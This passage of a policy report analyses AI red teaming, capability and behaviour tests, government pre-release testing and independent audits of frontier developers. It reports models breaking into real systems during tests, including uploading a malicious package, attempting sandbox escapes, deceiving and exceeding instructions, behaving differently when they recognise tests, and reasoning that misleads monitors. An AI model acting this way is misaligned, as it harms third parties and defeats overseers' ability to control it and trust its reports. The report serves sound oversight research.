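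The 3/n bound is still too low, because real attackers learn from failed attempts and adjust, so their attempts are not independent. Wallace and colleagues found that an AI attacker that could refine its attack after each query succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. A thousand variations on one bad idea also amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, so a team can report a large n without learning much.

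The bound also covers only the attacks that the team tried, and the public will face new ones. In the late 2025 competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a better approach and reused it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once such an attack is public, the success rate the testers measured is a poor guide to how often people who copy the attack will succeed. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is a problem for all the evaluations in the next section.

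A clean result is much stronger evidence if the red team nearly always breaks unsafe systems and rarely breaks safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Nobody has established these percentages for real teams, though tests with planted faults could start to provide them.

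### How much depends on the testers

The results of a large red-teaming exercise can depend on a few participants. In an exercise with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with minimal changes. Four of these families each came from a single participant, including the one that worked in 21 scenarios. Without that person, the other participants might not have found it.

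Red-teaming results also depend on how long testers have. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. In a half-hour exercise, the first system in AISI's comparison would have failed and the second would probably have passed.

Access to the target can matter as much as skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could query the target. AISI found that models with public weights are particularly hard to protect, because anyone can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off outside monitoring. Testers also need permission to test closed models. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for it, got no reply and left those models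 out. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, which would help when companies don't reply.

Even the wording of the instructions changes the results. Feffer and colleagues wrote 45 versions of real red-team instructions, gave them to the same AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included examples of the target behaviour and 14% of the time without them. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack. Human testers may react differently from an AI attacker, and the effect of examples could partly reflect other differences between the original instructions. But the conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" does not depend on the exact figures.

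### Do two teams find the same faults?

There is little direct evidence on whether different red teams reach similar results on the same AI system. The closest comparison is between two tests of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. An automated campaign on Anthropic's models obtained 620 confirmed harmful responses from it, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that its safeguards held. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI looked only for reliable ways to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the automated campaign covered ten categories of harm. But a regulator who received only one of the reports would have formed a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

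The choice of attacks can have the same effect within one exercise. In the automated campaign, fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Other kinds of attack had double-digit success rates in at least some cases on all three models. A team that had used only the templates would have reported nearly perfect defences.

Studies of AI tools that search ordinary software for security flaws offer a more controlled comparison, though only by analogy. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), one pass by a tool found on average 68% of the flaws that the same tool found in four passes. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each tool twice. Of the flaws that a tool found in either run, it found between 35% and 83% in both. If the same tool's findings vary this much between runs, the findings of two human teams with different backgrounds could well vary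 more.

A regulator can use the differences between two red teams' findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose team A finds 20 faults in a hiring tool, team B finds 15, and 10 are the same. Team B found half of team A's faults, so its 15 may be about half of all the faults, for a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, but it is more useful than a statement that testing was thorough.

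### What laws and standards ask for

The clearest legal duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The code of practice lists red teaming as one of several acceptable ways to evaluate a model. The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool, to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's outputs. This requirement gives the vendor a good reason to use red teaming from December 2027 but does not oblige it to.

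American law requires less. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their red-team results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 lets developers choose how to test their models.

A common method for red teaming is not close to ready. In April 2025, ISO/IEC began work on a technical specification for red teaming, TS 42119-7, which covers terms, risks, planning and execution. DIN's project entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still listed it as a work item in August 2026. Singapore has proposed a companion specification, TS 42119-8, on assessing the quality of generative AI. A working group has prepared a draft, but ISO/IEC says it builds on the unfinished TS 42119-7. TS 42119-7 will offer guidance, so auditors may find few firm requirements to check against even after it is published.

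In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on generative AI that recommends red teaming and describes expert, public and AI-assisted versions, but does not set a procedure. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by CAISI, which is part of NIST, argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. CAISI plans to use the competition data to advise on the design of future competitions. Woolslayer's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* also argues for continuous testing after release, though Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells such testing.

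Red teaming is hard to standardise because developers would train their models to resist any attacks a standard listed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks it faced from the late 2025 competition, but GPT-Red still succeeded occasionally, at a rate below 4%. A standard could more sensibly specify what the team must record: the threat model, the instructions, the testers' skills, the hours they spent, the access they had, and every attempt they made.

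### Is it for show?

Feffer and colleagues build on a 2024 survey led by Feffer. The survey found that red teaming lacked structure, and its title raised the possibility that the practice was "security theater". That suspicion is reasonable, because a developer can choose a friendly team, give it a narrow brief and three days, and then announce that experts have red-teamed the model. The developer may not have to fix what the team finds, and most of the serious findings in the Belfer Center's review drew no adequate public response.

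The main reply to the charge that red teaming is only for show is that red teams repeatedly find real faults, including thousands of working attacks. AISI found attacks that worked across a range of malicious requests in every system it tested, and entrants in both competitions found working attacks against every model. Some developers have used such findings to improve their models. GPT-5.6, for example, became harder to manipulate after training against GPT-Red.

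But if every system fails, a regulator cannot use a red team's success to tell which systems are dangerous. Kaur similarly argues that a method's success rate provides no evidence of whether a system is safe if the method breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often. The effort needed to break a system is a better measure. AISI's times of 10 minutes and seven hours distinguish two systems that would both have failed a pass-or-fail test. FAR.AI measures effort in money, and it broke two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each. A regulator could compare such figures across developers if the testers had the same access and definition of success.

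Regulators can already ask for red-team reports as a source of information, and a full log can show that a developer did the testing it was required to do. A severe fault that a second team can reproduce justifies delaying a system's release until the developer has fixed the fault and repeated retests fail to reproduce it. Regulators should rely on a report of no faults only if they know how often the red team finds faults that someone else has planted.

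## Capability and behaviour tests

Capability and behaviour tests give every model the same tasks and produce a score, whereas a red team can change its attack at any time. A regulator can therefore use the tests to compare models and decide in advance how to respond to a given result. Developers and governments already restrict or delay models based on such tests, and China uses them to decide which services may open to the public.

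### How to build a dangerous-capability test

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Like a red-team exercise, it starts with a threat model. Suppose a developer worries that a small criminal gang could use its model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. The threat model would describe the gang's skills and budget, the hospital's defences and each step of the attack.

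The evaluators then turn those steps into tasks. They might build a copy of a typical hospital network and ask the model to get in, steal a password and reach the records server. Scoring each step separately is easier than scoring the whole attack, but it can mislead, because a fairly small rise in the step score can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five independent steps and the model manages each one 80% of the time, it will complete the attack about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per step, it will complete the attack about 77% of the time.

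For tasks in which a person would do most of the work, such as making a pathogen, evaluators can measure "uplift" instead. They give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. This comes closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the results are ready.

The score also depends on how much effort evaluators put into prompting, which they call elicitation. A model that fails with one plain prompt may succeed with better instructions, hacking tools and 50 attempts. A model may also refuse a task it can do, so evaluators often ask for a version without safeguards. Success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still have the ability.

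Finally, the developer needs a threshold and a rule about what happens when a model reaches it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a model that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold describes a real-world ability, so someone still has to judge what a score on an artificial network implies about it. Easy tests help at first, because a model that cannot break into a badly defended network is unlikely to break into a well-defended one. Once models pass the easy tests, those tests no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold.

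OpenAI reached that point in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it could not rule out critical capabilities after internal tests of GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model in September with the critical designation and limited access to the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

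### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed, while a behaviour test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, almost any modern model can write a convincing lie. To test whether it tends to lie, an evaluator might give it a task it cannot finish and count how often it falsely reports success.

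Extra effort by evaluators helps in a capability test, because real attackers will try hard too, but it can distort the result of a behaviour test. A scenario designed to provoke bad behaviour may provoke some that would almost never occur in ordinary use. Evaluators also need to know how often the provoking situation arises. If a model cheats on 30% of impossible tasks, it will cheat about 300 times in a million tasks when one task in 1,000 is impossible, and about 30,000 times when one in ten is.

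### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's capability and behaviour tests went wrong at the same time. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capability tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

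The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment left the connection open. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as a simulation.

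Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. Its later experiments made that explanation less convincing. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and gave it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

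None of Anthropic's pre-release behaviour tests had indicated misconduct this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A weak signal did come from comparing two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had extra training on when to accept failure and stop. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check for behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Anthropic released that version because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found it more usable, a decision the company now considers a mistake. The tests could not distinguish an acceptable version of the model from a slightly worse one, which tests used as a release gate need to do.

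Anthropic then built simulated scenarios based on the incidents. The table shows how often five of its models took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, and how often they tried to escape a restricted environment during ordinary coding work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
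| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did worse than Sonnet 4.6 in one scenario and far better in the other, so neither figure could serve as a general safety score. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is cautious about the rates because the AI that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often such conditions occur in real use.

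### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

The same problem affects benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance. About 27% relied on convenience samples, meaning questions that were easy to obtain rather than representative of the skill being tested.

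One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones. A capability test could have a similar flaw if its artificial network contained only well-known software faults. The review covered papers from research conferences rather than governments' own tests, so its percentages don't show how many government tests are flawed.

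Test results can depend more on how the questions are worded than on which model is tested. UK AISI tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Across 17 text models, the disclosure rate for direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, and the choice of model explained 10–18%. A regulator that used one narrow set of questions could therefore rank the models wrongly.

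Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that a test measures the intended quality and that its result holds in realistic conditions, a property called ecological validity. Anthropic's tests could measure hacking skill reasonably well and still provide little evidence of what a model would do against a real target.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that leading models were good at spotting tests. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets.

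Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise suggests that recognising a test can make a model behave worse, although the usual worry is that it will behave better. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The newer models took such actions less often partly because they were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation. A more realistic test might therefore have given lower rates. The danger is that a model may mistake a real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

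Models can also behave differently depending on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in a study published with the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026. They gave Claude the same tasks with 280 different user identities, including well-known AI researchers, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. In one task, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it would be to actually do it.

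The effects were small on average. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its choice, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The effects were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers also tested her identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

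These shifts are too small to invalidate most tests, and Zhong and colleagues do not consider them obviously harmful so far. But they affect how evaluators should work, because a safety researcher who tests a model from a work account may see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees, and a test that uses invented names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real ones.

This is also getting harder to detect from a model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces in the comparison, while the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Reasoning can also mislead monitors. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50%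 when it could not.

Some behaviour tests start partway through a conversation in which evaluators wrote the model's earlier turns. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9–35% of planted turns that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without reporting that anything was wrong. A conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer, while a difference in style mainly affected whether it flagged the turn as foreign. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model that reports nothing has accepted the planted turns as its own.

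Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a regulator needs artificial tests to look for rare dangers and samples of real use to check whether those tests predict how the model behaves in practice.

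### Government testing before release

The UK and US governments test frontier models before release, mostly by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department and has no power of its own to block a model. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer and the rest of government, and the developer decides what to fix.

The American counterpart, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, that experts from other agencies can take part, and that some testing can happen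 in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

In June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) added a second channel. It told agencies to create a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

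The government's next steps looked less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to their removal from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that Congress has not explicitly authorized. The Center is a progressive advocacy group that often criticizes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

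Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the government cannot lawfully require approval before a model's release unless a statute authorizes it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. Export controls let the government restrict models without a formal approval process, but they do not specify which test a developer's model has to pass.

The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two criticisms are not independent. The question about foreign governments matters a lot to the UK institute,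 whose work depends on access to American models.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so a government could publish who decides, how long a review takes, what happens after a bad result and how a developer can appeal.

Government testers also have to contain the models they test. Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in the hacking tests that led the UK institute to pause its riskiest work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The models' internet access was deliberate in these tests, unlike in Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Improving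 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### China's question bank

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment that includes testing, and to register with the authorities, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out the assessment. The standard is formally only recommended, but the authorities judge registrations against it.

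| What the test checks | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in specialised fields. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible because without it a company could pass the other two tests with a service that refused almost everything.

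This gate is more clearly defined than anything in British or American practice, but passing it doesn't mean very much. Some risks need only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a service could fail every question about one of them and lose about one percentage point. The company also writes its own question bank, and the UK finding on phrasing suggests that real users' questions could produce quite different results. The pass marks apply to the content of answers, so they would not show whether an agent can break into a hospital's network.

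The Chinese test also shows that a well-defined pass-fail requirement can serve aims that other governments would reject. A fixed pass mark makes a rule easier to apply consistently, whether the rule protects people from discrimination or suppresses political criticism.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. The model's main selling point was therefore closely related to the behaviour that made it fail the tests.

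OpenAI gave up a product launch because of behaviour tests, which is the best evidence so far that such tests can stop a release. It had little commercial reason to do this unless it took the results seriously. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. To rely on a similar decision, a regulator would need to know the scores, the pass mark and whether the company had fixed that mark before seeing the results. The regulator would also want the same information about the models that passed.

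A check at public release can come too late, because an agent can cause harm while only its developer is using it, as the Medicare breach showed. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. It had earlier paused training in response to the Hugging Face hack, not to a test score. OpenAI says it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28 under stricter security requirements.

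### Informing, triggering safeguards and gating release

Capability and behaviour tests are ready to inform regulators. They have found dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that nobody could have identified from a company's policies. A score is hard to interpret by itself, so a regulator should also ask which tasks were used, how much effort went into prompting the model, how many times the test was run, which safeguards were in place and whether the model showed any signs of recognising the test.

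Capability tests are also ready to trigger safeguards, even though they make mistakes. Suppose 30 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the test flags | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Models the test clears | 6 | 63 | 9% |

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million in delay and lost sales, while releasing a dangerous model without them causes $2 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards prevent nearly all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Both the models the test flagged and those it cleared exceed that threshold, so both need safeguards. The test would have to catch about 98% of dangerous models to bring the risk among cleared models below 1%. It therefore makes sense to act when tests "cannot rule out"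 a capability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, instead of waiting for proof.

A bad result on a behaviour test can trigger safeguards, such as closer monitoring or less autonomy. A good result is a much weaker reason to remove safeguards, since Anthropic's tests had raised no warning about Mythos 5.

For the same reason, regulators cannot yet rely on either kind of test alone to approve a release. A reproducible bad result is enough to delay a release, as is a severe red-team finding, provided that the law lets the regulator do so and lets the developer challenge the decision. To rely on a good result, the regulator would need to know how often the test misses dangerous models.

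Evaluators can start to measure that by testing models they have deliberately made worse. Anthropic did this in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face hack. None of the production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. So the scenario can expose at least one kind of bad model. A regulator would need similar results for many kinds, including models trained to hide their faults, before it could approve a release based on a clean score.

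## Independent audits of frontier developers

OpenAI wrote the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, ran them and judged the results. In an independent audit, someone outside the company would check such decisions, as well as its security, its internal use of AI and whether it keeps its promises. Illinois will require such audits from 2028. Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, though largely on the companies' terms.

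### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell apart audits that differ in depth but report the same result. For example, an auditor who spends three weeks with one model and one who spends three years inside a company may both report that they found no serious problems.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Forecast readiness |
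|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, plus some internal documents | Runs its own tests, does limited red teaming, interviews key staff | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents | Repeats some of the company's tests, does extensive red teaming, compares decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
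| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, plus any process, decision or relevant employee | Monitors models and computing use continuously, reviews major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings | Verifies the hardware, inspects without warning, uses several separate teams | Possibly late 2027 |

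The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a developer says it tested a new model for help with biological weapons before release. An AAL-1 auditor would read the documents and run some tests, but would take the company's word for most of the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and use a statistical signature to check that customers get the model that was tested. These checks would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a riskier model that the company never mentioned. An AAL-3 auditor could look for that model in full records of the company's computing use. AAL-4 is for cases where the company might have falsified those records too, such as when checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

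Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the most advanced developers move to AAL-2 soon.

### How the forecasts held up

The AAL-2 forecast was too optimistic. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. Access improved a lot, but mostly in October and November rather than by the middle of the year. Standard methods have not arrived. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer.

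AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks very unlikely. It requires several accredited auditors on multi-year engagements, authority to examine anything, and payment from someone other than the company. Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has announced comes close to meeting all these requirements. The forecast dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment beginning soon, so missing them would not prove the forecasts wrong, but legislators should not write either date into law.

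### Why a clean audit of one model can mislead

As the first section described, an accurate audit can give a false picture of a company if the auditor misses a riskier version of the product or the company changes a setting afterwards. Brundage and colleagues describe two more ways this can happen.

An AI system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. For example, a model might refuse to plan a cyberattack in a single chat but help with each step if the steps are requested in separate chats, or if software connects the model to other tools. An auditor who tested only single chats would correctly report that the model refused, but would miss these risks.

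A company can also protect its product better than its secrets. It might monitor its public service carefully but leave the model's weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

The Medicare breach fits this pattern because the OpenAI agent responsible was internal and ran without the public models' usual safeguards. A completely accurate audit of ChatGPT could still have missed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Computing records matter because a large amount of unexplained use could indicate a model the auditor wasn't told about.

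Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. Outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face hack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo does embedded evaluations itself and gains if companies accept the argument, but the timing of the hack supports it.

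### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly presents the audit as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, but the auditor will mostly verify that a company followed rules it wrote for itself.

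The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's disclosure law. A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, submit summaries to the state of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

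The audit required by the statute is narrower than *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it summarises the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The audit need not cover Section 15, which contains the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the company reported its incidents. The auditor might still examine incident reporting indirectly, because Section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, and the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

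The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", require auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited, or ever require a company to change auditors. It also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

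An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which seems reasonable. However, the firm needs no prior approval, and the Act requires it to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" even though frontier AI auditing has no such standards of its own.

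The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "material", but an explicit right to interview staff and test models would be safer, especially if Chiodo is right that auditors primarily need access to people.

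The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

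The state can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The Act gives the state no clear right to demand an unredacted copy. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, since another clause exempts any unredacted copy it holds from public-records requests. The lack of a clear right is arguably the law's worst flaw, because the regulator may know little more than the public about why an auditor reached its conclusion.

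A company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost, so it alone would not deter a company from skipping its first audit, though the embarrassment probably would. The Act does not penalize auditors who do poor work.

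The Illinois agency may also let developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. None exists yet, but the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a part on independent verification.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports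 and makes sure problems get fixed.

This structure is sensible, and its controls should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways, which the Illinois audit may not cover. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could eventually add some outside pressure.

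Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that gives a specialist team months of access and one that hires the consultants who designed its controls, with a narrow brief, could both claim to have met the same commitment. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs, since an evaluator may test a model without checking anything against stated criteria.

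### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

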